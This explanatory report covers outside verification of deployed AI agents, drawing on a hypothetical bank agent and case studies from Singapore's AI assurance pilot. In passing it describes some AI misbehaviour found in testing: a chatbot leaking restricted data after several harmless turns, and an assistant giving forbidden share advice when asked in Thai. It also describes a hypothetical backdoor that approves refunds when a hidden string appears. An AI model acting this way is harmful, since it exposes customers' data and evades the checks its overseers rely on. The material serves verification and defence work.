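# Verifying AI systems inside a customer's own infrastructure: access, confidentiality and the independence of the verifier

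## The parties, the system and the place of testing

In outside verification, a firm that neither built nor runs an AI system checks whether the system does what the organisation running it claims. The organisation often keeps the system on computers that outsiders cannot reach. Either the firm gets access to those computers or the organisation sends something out of them, and both options put somebody's secrets at risk.

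A hypothetical bank has a customer-service agent, a program that answers customers in ordinary language and can act for them, for instance by refunding a fee. The agent handles one million conversations a month. The bank runs most of it in a private part of a public cloud, but the language model that writes the answers runs on another company's machines, and the agent calls it over the network. The bank hires an outside firm to test the agent and write a report.

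The bank is the operator, the outside firm is the verifier, and the company that made the model is the model supplier. A relying party is anyone who acts on the report. Accountants have long used similar roles. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes a responsible party, a practitioner who examines its work, and users who depend on the result. The model supplier has no fixed place in that scheme, which causes much of the difficulty with AI systems.

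| Party | In the example | Wants to learn | Wants to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The bank | Where the agent fails, and whether it is fit for customers | Customer conversations, internal documents, the agent's instructions and filter rules |
| Verifier | The outside firm | How the agent behaves, and why | Test questions and scoring methods |
| Model supplier | The company hosting the model | Faults in its model, if the test finds any | The model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its design and its safeguards |
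| Relying party | A regulator, an insurer, the bank's board | Whether the report is a sound basis for a decision | Usually nothing that bears on the test |

Hiring an outside firm does not by itself make the check a third-party one. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, a third party is independent of whoever provides the thing under examination and has no interest in it as a user. A consultant who works on the bank's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party check. If an insurer sends a firm in on its own behalf, that is second-party. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use a looser test: the assessors must come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would admit the bank's own internal audit department. (Who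 pays is a further matter, and ICAEW allows either the responsible party or the users to engage the practitioner.)

Most of the detailed writing on outside checks concerns the companies that develop the strongest models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes companies that only deploy models built by others. Its definitions apply well enough to the bank, but its plans for access apply less well because the bank, unlike a developer, does not hold the model's weights.

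### What counts as the system

Suppose a bank customer asks for an overdraft fee to be refunded. The agent's software puts the bank's standing instructions before the question, searches the bank's documents for the fee rules, and sends all of this text to the supplier's model. The model outputs a request to look up the account. The software runs the lookup and returns the result, and the model then drafts an answer or outputs a request to issue the refund. A filter checks the draft before the customer sees it. Settings control how many documents the search returns, how many steps the agent may take and which version of the model it calls.

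The deployed AI system is the model together with the instructions, retrieved documents, tools, filters and settings that the bank uses with it in practice. A trace is the record of the steps between the customer's request and the answer.

Someone who tests only the model will miss faults that arise elsewhere in the system. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), gives the example of an error that appears as an invented historical fact in a bare model and as an invented refund policy in a customer-service chatbot. An agent with tools may tell the customer it has done something it has not, or process the wrong refund, which no test of the bare model would reveal because the bare model cannot issue refunds.

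Retrieval is the best-measured case. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), the small open model Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time on its own and 7.9% of the time with retrieved documents, even though those documents were safe. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tried to separate the possible causes. It put 346 harmful questions to five small open models under four conditions: no documents, documents that contained the answer, documents on the topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer 6.4% of the time with no documents and 41.3% of the time when the documents contained the answer. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate rose from 15.9% to 82.9%. Random documents made every model safer, so a longer input alone was not enough to cause the increase. On-topic documents without the answer clearly raised the rate of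 unsafe responses only for Qwen, so safe documents had a weaker effect here than the 2025 experiments suggest.

These are small models answering questions about weapons and crime, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to a bank. The ranking is more informative, because Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer. A supplier's safety scores for a model tested without documents are therefore a poor guide to how it will behave with the bank's own files.

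The software that feeds a model its input and carries out its tool calls, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, also affects test results. On 15 retail customer-service tasks in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o scored 0.667 with one scaffold and 0.400 with another. Chance may account for much of that gap, because the sample is tiny and another model's score moved by 0.133 when its configuration was rerun unchanged. But larger comparisons point the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under its maker's own, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored 6,204 runs across 66 configurations and found that the ranking of models reversed from one harness to another. They trace much of this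 to how harnesses report errors. Models start nearly all repairs themselves, and their success depends partly on whether the harness returns the error in a form the model can use.

Changes to settings and instructions can make an AI system perform worse even when the model stays the same. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant, and in April it added an instruction to be less wordy. In its post-mortem, Anthropic said that the instruction, combined with other prompt changes, had hurt coding quality, and that its internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults users reported. The model's weights and the programming interface (API) through which other companies call it were unaffected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), so a verifier testing through the API would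 not have found these faults.

Verification practice has been slow to move from testing models to testing full systems. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. They selected 58 documents because the audits looked beyond the model, yet some of these still reported model accuracy as though it were system performance. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for this kind of mistake, in which a test of a part is used to draw a conclusion about the whole. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singapore pilot that made it a ground rule to test the application and not just the model.

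Model tests are still useful. When the agent leaks account data, testing components separately can show whether the leak starts in a tool or in the final answer. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That seems too strong for a narrow claim that a verifier can check from outside the model, such as that the agent quotes only fees in the published tariff. The argument is much more convincing for a claim that the agent will never behave in some rare and dangerous way.

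### Who controls the hardware

An on-premise system runs on hardware that the operator physically controls, such as servers in the bank's own data centre. A virtual private cloud (VPC) is a network-isolated part of a public cloud. The operator administers it, but the cloud company owns the machines and keeps them in its buildings.

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) defines a private cloud as one reserved for a single organisation, on or off its premises, whoever owns it. The bank calls its virtual private cloud (VPC) a private cloud, but under the NIST definition it is part of a public cloud. A customer who rents infrastructure this way controls the operating systems, storage and applications, but not the underlying infrastructure.

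Day to day the difference hardly shows. It matters once the parties stop taking each other's word. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe two things that a dishonest computing provider could in theory do: look at all the data on its machines, and run a different program from the one the customer asked for while sending back false results. In a VPC that power lies with the cloud company. If the bank moves everything on-premise, the cloud company drops out and the bank itself holds the power, including over any test questions the verifier brings with it. (Enclaves, parts of a processor that encrypt what they are working on, are an attempt to take it away from whoever runs the machine.)

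### Tests, monitoring, audits and certificates

A one-off test measures the system once, by a set procedure. The verifier might put 1,000 questions to a copy of the agent in a staging environment, with no real customers. Suppose the agent gives a seriously wrong answer once in every 10,000 conversations, which affects about 100 customers a month. If the 1,000 questions resemble ordinary traffic, the test will still show no such answer about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). Singapore AISI therefore advises testers of higher-risk systems to seek out edge cases deliberately.

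Continuous monitoring repeats the checks while the system is in use. A reviewer who examined 10,000 of the bank's conversations each month would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of those wrong answers. Monitoring also detects changes in the system, which matters because Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the software around a model changes.

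An audit compares evidence with requirements set in advance. If the requirement is that the agent never refunds more than £50 without human approval, the auditor will look at the refund tool's permissions, the record of changes to them, a sample of traces and answers to test questions. Certification is a third party's formal statement, after a review and a decision, that the system has met the requirements. A test score of 94% can support certification only if the required score has been specified. The statement has a defined scope, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC add that it is not in itself a legal guarantee.

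The terms "audit" and "assurance" have no agreed meanings. Kim and colleagues, who borrow from business accounting, use "audit" for an examination of outcomes that mostly takes place after deployment and tends to be punitive. They treat it as one element of assurance, which also examines the processes behind the outcomes, runs through the system's whole life and aims at improvement. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) likewise treats auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession. But the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose cover governance, staff interviews and security practice, most of which Kim and colleagues would call assurance, and Brundage and colleagues use "assurance" to mean the degree of confidence an audit earns. Someone relying on a report about the bank therefore learns little from whether it is called an audit or assurance,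 and should look for the requirements, the dates and the parts of the system that the verifier examined.

### What the operator can and cannot open

The bank can show the verifier its instructions, documents, tool permissions, filters and traces, but it may not want to. The UK government lists commercial confidentiality among the reasons firms under audit hold information back, along with the fear of sharing too much and weakening their own security. The bank sends text to the model's supplier and receives text back. It has no copy of the weights and cannot see the computation inside the model, so it cannot give the verifier access to either. Only the supplier can, and the supplier is not party to the bank's contract with the verifier.

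Suppliers have strong reasons to refuse to hand over a model's weights. Training a leading model costs a great deal, and a competitor or criminal could use a stolen copy. Some evaluators get direct access to weights for high-stakes safety work, but Trask and colleagues report that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the owner, such as its own employees. They know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights simply to keep a test secret. A firm that a bank has hired to check a customer-service agent is unlikely to get them either.

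The verifier can have white-box access if the model is open-weight, because the bank downloads the published weights and runs the model itself. The verifier can then inspect the weights and the model's internal activity, and even retrain a copy. The bank still may not know what data the maker trained the model on. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) draws the same contrast for a public agency that scores grant applications with AI. When the agency uses an outside provider, the provider wants to protect its weights and the agency may want to hide its scoring rubric from the provider. When the agency runs the model itself, there is no provider whose weights need protecting, but the agency must still keep the rubric from applicants who would tailor their applications to it.

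### Three secrets and no neutral place

The bank's case therefore involves three secrets: the operator's data, the supplier's weights and the verifier's tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the conflict formally. Let P be the set of things a party wants to keep private and R the set of things it needs from the other side. A verifier V and a model owner M have a privacy problem if R<sub>V</sub> ∩ P<sub>M</sub> is not empty, that is, if the verifier needs something the owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs something the verifier wants to keep private, so that R<sub>M</sub> ∩ P<sub>V</sub> is not empty either.

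Their analysis has two parties because it concerns developers. In the bank's case, the bank and the supplier divide the role of model owner. The verifier needs real conversations, which the bank wants to hide, and for some purposes the model's weights, which the supplier wants to hide. The bank wants to see the questions its agent failed so that it can fix the faults, but the verifier wants to reuse those questions.

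The verifier keeps its questions secret from the bank and the supplier because either could make the results unreliable. A bank that knew the questions in advance could add the answers to the agent's documents and pass without improving anything else. A supplier that logged the questions might train on them, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite evidence that test material had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models.

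The party that controls the machines on which a test runs is the best protected. *TRUCE* (2024) describes the two simplest arrangements for a private test. The owner can keep the model behind an interface and receive the questions, so the tester has to trust the owner. Or the tester can run an open model on its own machines, so the tester has to be trusted. Running the bank's whole agent on the verifier's machines would keep the questions safe, but customer records would have to leave the bank's network, and the supplier would have to hand over its model weights or keep receiving every question through its interface.

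Testing inside the bank's VPC keeps the records where they are, but the bank's administrators can then read the verifier's questions, and so, in principle, can the cloud company. The supplier sees them too, because the agent forwards each question to the hosted model in plain text, along with any documents it has retrieved. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but they depend on trust between the parties, and Trask and colleagues point out that an inadvertent leak can still happen. *Attestable Audits* (2025) starts from much the same deadlock, in which suppliers will not share weights, auditors show their tests only to regulators, and the machines belong to someone else.

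If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers, neither the supplier nor the cloud company is involved any longer. The bank and the verifier still have to decide whether the verifier sends its questions to the bank or the bank sends its records to the verifier.

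## Where the verifier's software runs and what leaves the operator's network

A testing platform stores questions, sends them to an AI system, collects the answers and scores them. The verifier can run the platform on its own machines and reach the bank's agent from outside, or install the platform inside the bank's network. A programme in Singapore has publicly documented in detail how firms handle this choice. Most of that record applies to the bank because it covers applications that organisations had put to use, not developers' models.

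### The Singapore pilot and the Sandbox

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. Seventeen organisations put forward their generative AI applications, and 16 specialist firms tested them. About half of the 33 participants came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places. Sixteen of the applications were live, though seven of these were only in beta or open to a limited group of users. Five served customers or the public.

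The AI Verify Foundation set five ground rules for the pilot. An application had to use at least one large language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images, sound or video), and it had to be live or intended to go live. The exercise had to consist of technical tests rather than a review of processes. The tester had to test the whole application and be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed it. Because IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results, the pilot is weak evidence of how accurate outside tests are, though it is good evidence of how they run.

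Ten testers used their own platforms. The AI Verify Foundation reports that these were difficult to install in the operators' networks in the short time available. Testers could use them without installing them there if the operator opened an interface to the application, or sent inputs, outputs or traces outside the network with safeguards such as anonymisation. The other testers combined custom scripts with code they already had. In at least two cases, the operator gave the tester access to a staging environment. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, and many pairs of firms each spent a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

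Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Five had trouble with confidentiality, privacy or security, but this count understates the harm from secrecy, which was also one reason why test data was scarce. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025), the accountancy firm PwC tested a chatbot at the bank UOB. PwC had to write its own reference answers because the bank kept its real questions and expert-checked answers confidential.

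IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. Each engagement lasts up to three months, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) requires participants to test on the operator's or the tester's own systems. The Sandbox supplies no test environment, and the results stay confidential to the operator and the tester. By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot, because it equals the pilot's 17 plus the 13 in the latest group.

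Participants in the Sandbox do not have to publish their results, but some have. In the AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights*, Knovel Engineering tested a chatbot that gives business figures to managers at City Developments Limited (CDL), a property company. Knovel connected the chatbot's interface to its own platform and used seven accounts with different access rights to four areas of data. In a fresh session, the chatbot refused an indirect question about data the user had no right to see. After several turns of legitimate requests, it answered the same question. A second round of tests confirmed that CDL had fixed this, but the chatbot now also refused to explain its reasoning, which it had done properly before.

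### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | Installed at the operator | What leaves the network | Who at the operator can read the tests | Common trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests sent to an interface | Nothing, or a small connecting service | Answers, and traces if the interface returns them | Anyone with access to the agent's logs | Limits on traffic, broken connections, hidden causes |
| Exported logs | Nothing | Conversations, or answers to agreed questions | The staff who run the questions | Missing steps, and a sample the verifier cannot check |
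| Split design | A scoring engine | Scores and other measurements | Administrators of the machines | Scores without the text behind them |
| Full installation | The whole platform | A results file, after review | Administrators of the machines | Slow approval and set-up |
| Air-gapped installation | The whole platform and any model it needs | Nothing by network; staff carry files out | Administrators of the machines | No access to hosted models |
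| Staff on site | Nothing, or tools on the operator's computers | Notes and a report | Administrators of the computers | Accounts, access rights, small samples |

As long as the bank's agent calls a hosted model, the model supplier can read the test questions too, wherever the verifier's software runs.

### Testing from outside

Connecting to an interface can take more work than it appears to. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes tests of the public chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport. The testing firm PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to a staging copy of the chatbot. The chatbot's developer spent roughly a week building and documenting a service to connect the two systems. PRISM Eval then upgraded its platform during the pilot, which broke the earlier scripts. A second tester, Guardrails AI, replayed simulated conversations through a sandbox interface and needed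 a temporary increase in the rate limit, the number of requests a system accepts in a given time.

Rate limits can determine how large a test is practical. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025), safeguards against abuse of the interface limited the testers to about 1,000 translations an hour, and long runs became unstable. At that rate, 27,000 prompts would take about 27 hours.

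An interface that returns only final answers also makes the causes of faults harder to find. Verify AI had only this kind of access when it tested a multinational insurer's road-safety chatbot, which accepted at most 300 characters at a time and ten questions in a row. The firm wrote scripts to work within those limits and sent at least 160,000 questions. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025), the chatbot often made things up, but Verify AI could not see which passages the software had retrieved, so finding the reason was slow and uncertain. If the bank's agent quotes a wrong fee, a verifier who sees only the answer can't easily tell whether the search returned an old tariff or the model misread the current one.

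Outside testing works best for behaviour that is wrong regardless of what the operator's records contain. Vulcan, another testing firm, ran 1,276 attacks, combining 11 threats, 29 techniques and 4 forms of language, on a staff assistant at the technology arm of Thailand's KASIKORNBANK. Vulcan needed no data from the bank's side and did not need it to review the test cases. The assistant was supposed to give no recommendations, but it named some shares when Vulcan asked in Thai for the best ones to buy, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*. The same method could show that the bank's agent gives investment advice, but not that it misstates a customer's balance, because the verifier would need to know the correct balance.

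### Exporting logs and outputs

The operator can instead run the system itself and send the verifier the outputs. Standard Chartered did this with a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. The bank started with 20 invented customers and two drafts for each, then created more cases with PwC, including unusual ones. It sent PwC the drafts, the data behind them and the tool's standing instructions. PwC turned the instructions into a checklist and had a language model check each draft against it. Contracts and internal risk reviews took considerable time before this work could start, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), which PwC prepared with the bank.

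UOB shared less. It withheld the exact prompts its staff use and feared that automated tests would slow other applications on the same infrastructure. So testers copied each question by hand into a sandbox version of the chatbot and exported the answer to PwC's software. The AI Verify Foundation accepts that the scores are only a proxy for the deployed tool's performance.

Another problem with exports of real traffic is that the operator picks what to send. If the bank hands over 10,000 of a month's million conversations, the verifier can't tell from the files whether the bank chose them at random. The bank could instead send a list of conversation ID numbers, without any text, and let the verifier draw the sample. The list might be incomplete, so the verifier should compare its length with another count, such as the number of calls on the model supplier's invoice. A fair sample can still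 lack the necessary detail, because some applications do not keep full enough traces of their live traffic, as the AI Verify Foundation notes.

### Installing the verifier's software

A split design scores conversations inside the operator's network and shows the results on a control panel that the verifier or its software vendor hosts. Arthur's *Deploy flexibly, your way* describes a product whose scoring engine runs beside the customer's applications and sends only anonymised measurements to the part that produces dashboards and alerts. In the bank's case, the engine might read a conversation and send out a line recording that a question about fees got a wrong answer, and when.

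Lines like that are enough to count errors and notice a rise, but somebody inside the network still has to read the conversation to settle whether the agent or the scorer made the mistake. Measurements can also reveal customer information. A language model that explains its score may quote the customer, and an average over a group of one reveals that person's value. The bank should therefore approve each field before it leaves the network, whatever the vendor calls it.

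A full installation puts the control panel inside as well. BrowserStack's *On-Prem Setup* describes a package that needs at least three machines and includes a dashboard, a service that receives traces, several programs that score them, and databases. Despite the title, it runs in a private network in the customer's Amazon cloud account, which makes it a VPC installation in this report's terms. BrowserStack states that the platform makes no calls back to BrowserStack's infrastructure, and Confident AI's *Self-Hosting* makes a similar promise for its product. The bank can check such promises against its own network logs. If the bank's staff choose the questions and run the platform, the verification is still a first-party check.

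An air-gapped installation has no network connection to the outside. The closest case in the pilot is a wealth management company that let LatticeFlow AI install its platform on the company's premises, in an offline sandbox, once it had passed security and governance checks. But the company excluded its prompts and documents from the analysis for privacy reasons. LatticeFlow used its own test data and concentrated on the core model, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* (2025). This focus on the model is hard to reconcile with the pilot's rule about testing the application. The case also shows that a verifier can run its software on a customer's premises and still not be allowed to use the customer's data.

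The bank's agent would not work behind an air gap, because it could not reach the supplier's model. The bank could substitute an open-weight model, but then the verifier would be testing a different system. Without a substitute, the verifier could examine only the parts that run without the supplier's model, such as the document search and the refund tool's permissions.

### Working inside the operator's environment

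The verifier's staff can also work on the operator's own computers, either on site or remotely. They can look up documents, question engineers and follow a fault from one component to the next. The operator does not have to approve a new platform, but the staff need accounts. QuantPi, a German testing firm, worked in a staging environment to test an investment research assistant made by Unique, which sells software to banks. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Research Assistant* (2025), strict security on both sides complicated the access rights, and the test accounts took more effort than either firm expected. The test used 200 samples, half anonymised real data and half altered versions, which the firms considered too few for general conclusions. They left some components untested, partly to protect intellectual property.

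The published hours give a rough idea of the effort in six of these cases.

| Case | How the tester reached the system | Operator's hours | Tester's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer and Verify AI | Scripts that read final answers | 8 | 38 |
| Unique and QuantPi | Test accounts in staging | 12, plus 4 for expert reviewers | 60 |
| Changi Airport and PRISM Eval | Interface to staging | 50, plus a week for the developer | 50 |
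| CDL and Knovel | Interface, with a second round | 50 | 240 |
| UOB and PwC | Questions copied by hand, answers exported | 80 | 520 |
| Standard Chartered and PwC | Outputs exported | 100 | 520 |

An arrangement that requires little effort from the operator can also give the verifier little insight. The insurer spent one working day on the test, and Verify AI struggled to explain the faults it found. Because the tests differed in scope, the table does not show which arrangement requires the least effort.

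### Inspecting the steps in between

The foundation advises testers to "look under the hood", meaning to check what an application does between the request and the answer. Its main example is a tool at Changi General Hospital that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care. The obvious test compares the final recommendation with an expert's. The testing firm SoftServe also compared the facts the model had extracted from the reports with the correct facts, and ran the extracted facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see what recommendation should follow.

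With these results, a tester can tell a misread report from a misapplied guideline. According to the AI Verify Foundation, SoftServe could run both extra checks with ordinary scripts, without a language model as judge. The foundation considers such checks necessary for agents. For the bank, the verifier would check the fee rule retrieved by the search against the tariff, the amount in the refund request against the rule, and the agent's message to the customer against what the refund tool did.

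The application must first record these steps. Four pilot projects lacked detailed enough tracing, and the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) says that whether such data exists depends partly on the application's design. The bank should therefore switch on full traces in the staging copy before the verifier arrives, whichever arrangement it uses.

### Choosing the scorer

Scripts can check answers against exact rules, such as the bank's £50 limit on refunds without human approval, and they run anywhere. Judging free text usually requires a language model or a person. Of the 17 pilot projects, 13 or 14 used a language model as a judge (the AI Verify Foundation gives both figures), and almost as many used human reviewers.

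A judge model can run inside the bank's network or on another company's machines. A hosted judge is easy to use and may be the strongest available, but every conversation it scores leaves the network. A local judge keeps the text inside, but the bank has to provide the hardware and an open-weight model, which may judge less well. A local judge is clearly practical for some tasks. LatticeFlow checked for harmful content with Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, along with other small models and human checks. Judging whether an answer about mortgage penalties is complete is much harder. The foundation's report doesn't compare local and hosted judges on the same answers, so the bank and the verifier would have to do that themselves. Cost is unlikely to decide the choice, since Standard Chartered's test incurred model charges of only a few hundred dollars.

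Using a model from the bank's existing supplier as the judge adds no new recipient of the agent's conversations, because the supplier already receives them. However, PwC's Leigh Bates warns in the foundation's report that a judge from the same family as the tested model may be biased, although PwC had not seen this in its own work.

A weaker judge can still produce a sound error rate if the verifier knows how often it is wrong. Suppose that 2% of the agent's answers are wrong, and that a local judge catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 5% of the good ones. It will flag 6.5% of all answers (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065), more than three times the true rate. The verifier can correct for this:

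true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

The correction fixes the total but not the individual verdicts. Only about a quarter of the flagged answers are wrong, so investigating them all would waste much of the bank's time. If a better judge caught 95% of wrong answers and falsely flagged 1% of correct ones, two in three of its flags would be right.

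People have to score a sample of the same answers to estimate the two error rates. Guardrails AI spent three or four rounds comparing its judges' decisions with the airport's criteria and making adjustments, then had reviewers check a sample from every topic. Reviewers have to see the text, so people still need access even when the judge runs locally. The bank can let them read the text on a screen inside the network but not copy it, and can first redact names and account numbers where the verdict does not depend on them.

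### One engagement in the bank's VPC

Suppose the bank chooses a full installation with a local judge. The bank and the verifier first agree on the scope and list the fields that may leave the network. The test will use invented customers, a refund tool that writes to a dummy ledger, and a staging copy of the agent with its current instructions, documents, filters and model version. A staging copy can differ from production in ways that affect the results. Standard Chartered's experience suggests allowing plenty of time for contracts, although QuantPi and Unique signed a confidentiality agreement quickly by reusing a template.

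The bank then opens a separate cloud account for the test, so that the verifier's software shares no databases or permissions with production. Installation needs far broader rights than testing. BrowserStack's package, for example, requires a user with full access to two Amazon services, one that creates infrastructure and one that runs clusters of machines. A bank engineer should hold that role and delete it after installation. The verifier's staff get a narrower role, with an expiry date, that lets them start tests and read results.

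The verifier delivers its software as a package. The bank scans it, copies it to an internal store and installs it from there. Confident AI's procedure first creates the cluster, database and storage, then installs the application. A bank engineer can read the script for each stage before running it. The verifier loads its questions just before the run, because the bank's administrators could read them once they were loaded.

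The bank blocks all outgoing traffic from the new account and then allows only the connections the test requires. The verifier's platform may call the staging agent and the local judge. The verifier's staff may reach the dashboard through the bank's remote-access system. The staging agent may call the supplier's model, as it does in production. Test questions leave the bank's network over this last connection, and a vendor's promise that its platform sends nothing outside doesn't cover them, even if it is true.

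The run starts with about 20 questions, to find broken connections. The verifier then asks the agent 1,000 questions five times each, because the same question can produce different answers. If four of the five answers to a question quote the same fee, the stability for that question is 80%. PwC also used this measure at UOB. At 1,000 conversations an hour, the run takes five hours. Some conversations should be long, because the CityInsights chatbot revealed restricted data only after several ordinary requests. In these, an invented customer should ask about opening hours and card fees before asking about somebody else's account.

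Scripts score the refunds and the other exact rules, and the local judge scores the wording. The verifier's reviewers read a few hundred conversations on screen to measure the judge's errors. All the customers are invented, so the reviewers see no personal data. If the verifier also wants to score real conversations, the bank has to decide what to redact.

The results file has 5,000 rows, each with a question number, a topic, a verdict and a score. Before the bank examines it, the verifier's staff record the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. A bank employee checks that the file contains only the agreed fields, paying most attention to any free text. The employee also checks the network log for connections that the rules should have blocked. Then the bank releases the file, and the verifier recomputes the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed. This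 check would not catch changes that an administrator made earlier, while the platform was still running.

The software should stay in place until the bank has fixed the faults and the verifier has tested again, because repairs can break things that worked before. CDL's repairs did this, and the AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes the same problem with repairs to a training chatbot for medical students.

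Removing the verifier's software takes more than an uninstall command. BrowserStack warns that uninstalling deletes all application data, but its database makes automated backups, which may hold the verifier's questions. If the software runs in a separate account, the bank can delete the backups, storage and roles together and close the account. Copies of the questions will remain in the staging agent's logs and perhaps in the supplier's. The bank will also want to keep the conversations in which its agent failed, and the verifier should not use those questions again.

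## What each level of access allows a verifier to find

A verifier's access to the model's internals is separate from its knowledge of the rest of the system. A verifier that installs its software in the bank's network still cannot see inside the model, which runs on the supplier's machines. It may have every trace the agent produces but know nothing about the model beyond the text the model returned.

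A verifier can have three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, the verifier can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or selected activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). White-box access covers all the weights, activations and gradients (measures of how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly). It also lets the verifier fine-tune the model (train it further).

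Contextual information is what the verifier learns from documents, logs, training details, earlier test results and interviews. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls access to this information "outside-the-box."

Writers define the middle level, "grey-box" access, differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for an investigator who has the logs, instructions, document store and tool records but cannot see inside the model. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) uses it for tests that draw on knowledge of the client's organisation and users, though the model may stay completely opaque. On the scale above, both describe black-box access with plenty of contextual information, which the bank can offer without asking its supplier for anything.

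### Black-box access

With only the chat interface, the verifier can ask questions whose answers it knows, repeat and rephrase them, hold long conversations and try to make the agent misbehave. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort test methods by the access they need, with red-teaming (deliberate attacks) and tests on unfamiliar kinds of input at the black-box end. At the bank, these tests can reveal wrong fees, forbidden investment advice, leaks of another customer's data and worse service in some languages than in others.

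How much a clean result proves is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the agent fails in a share p of ordinary conversations, and the verifier draws n test conversations at random from the same kind of traffic. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a run with no failures would be less than one in twenty.

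| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million conversations a month |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | About 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |

Most testers in the Singapore pilot ran a few hundred cases, so a perfect score there would fall near the top of this table. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 tests. Scoring errors raise it too. If the scorer misses one wrong answer in five, 300 apparently clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.24%.

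The bound holds only if the tests resemble the traffic. Suppose 2% of the bank's customers dispute a refund and the agent mishandles half of those disputes. It fails in 1% of all conversations, or 10,000 a month. A verifier who asks only about fees and opening hours will see no failures in 300 tests or in 30,000. A random sample of 300 conversations would include about six disputes and show about three failures. Deliberately difficult questions are good at finding faults, but the failure rate on them is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. A bound for ordinary traffic also does not apply to an attacker, who chooses inputs to cause failures.

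If an agent fails on particular questions rather than at random, asking 1,000 questions five times each gives the verifier little more information than asking them once. More distinct questions would help, but scoring them costs money, especially when people must judge the answers. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes protocols in which the model's owner evaluates the many records needed to support a statistical claim and the auditor checks far fewer.

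A verifier can't practically run enough black-box tests to find a fault that only a rare input triggers. Suppose someone has trained a backdoor into the model, a hidden response that makes it approve any refund request containing a certain twelve-character string. Ordinary conversations won't contain the string, and the verifier is unlikely to guess it.

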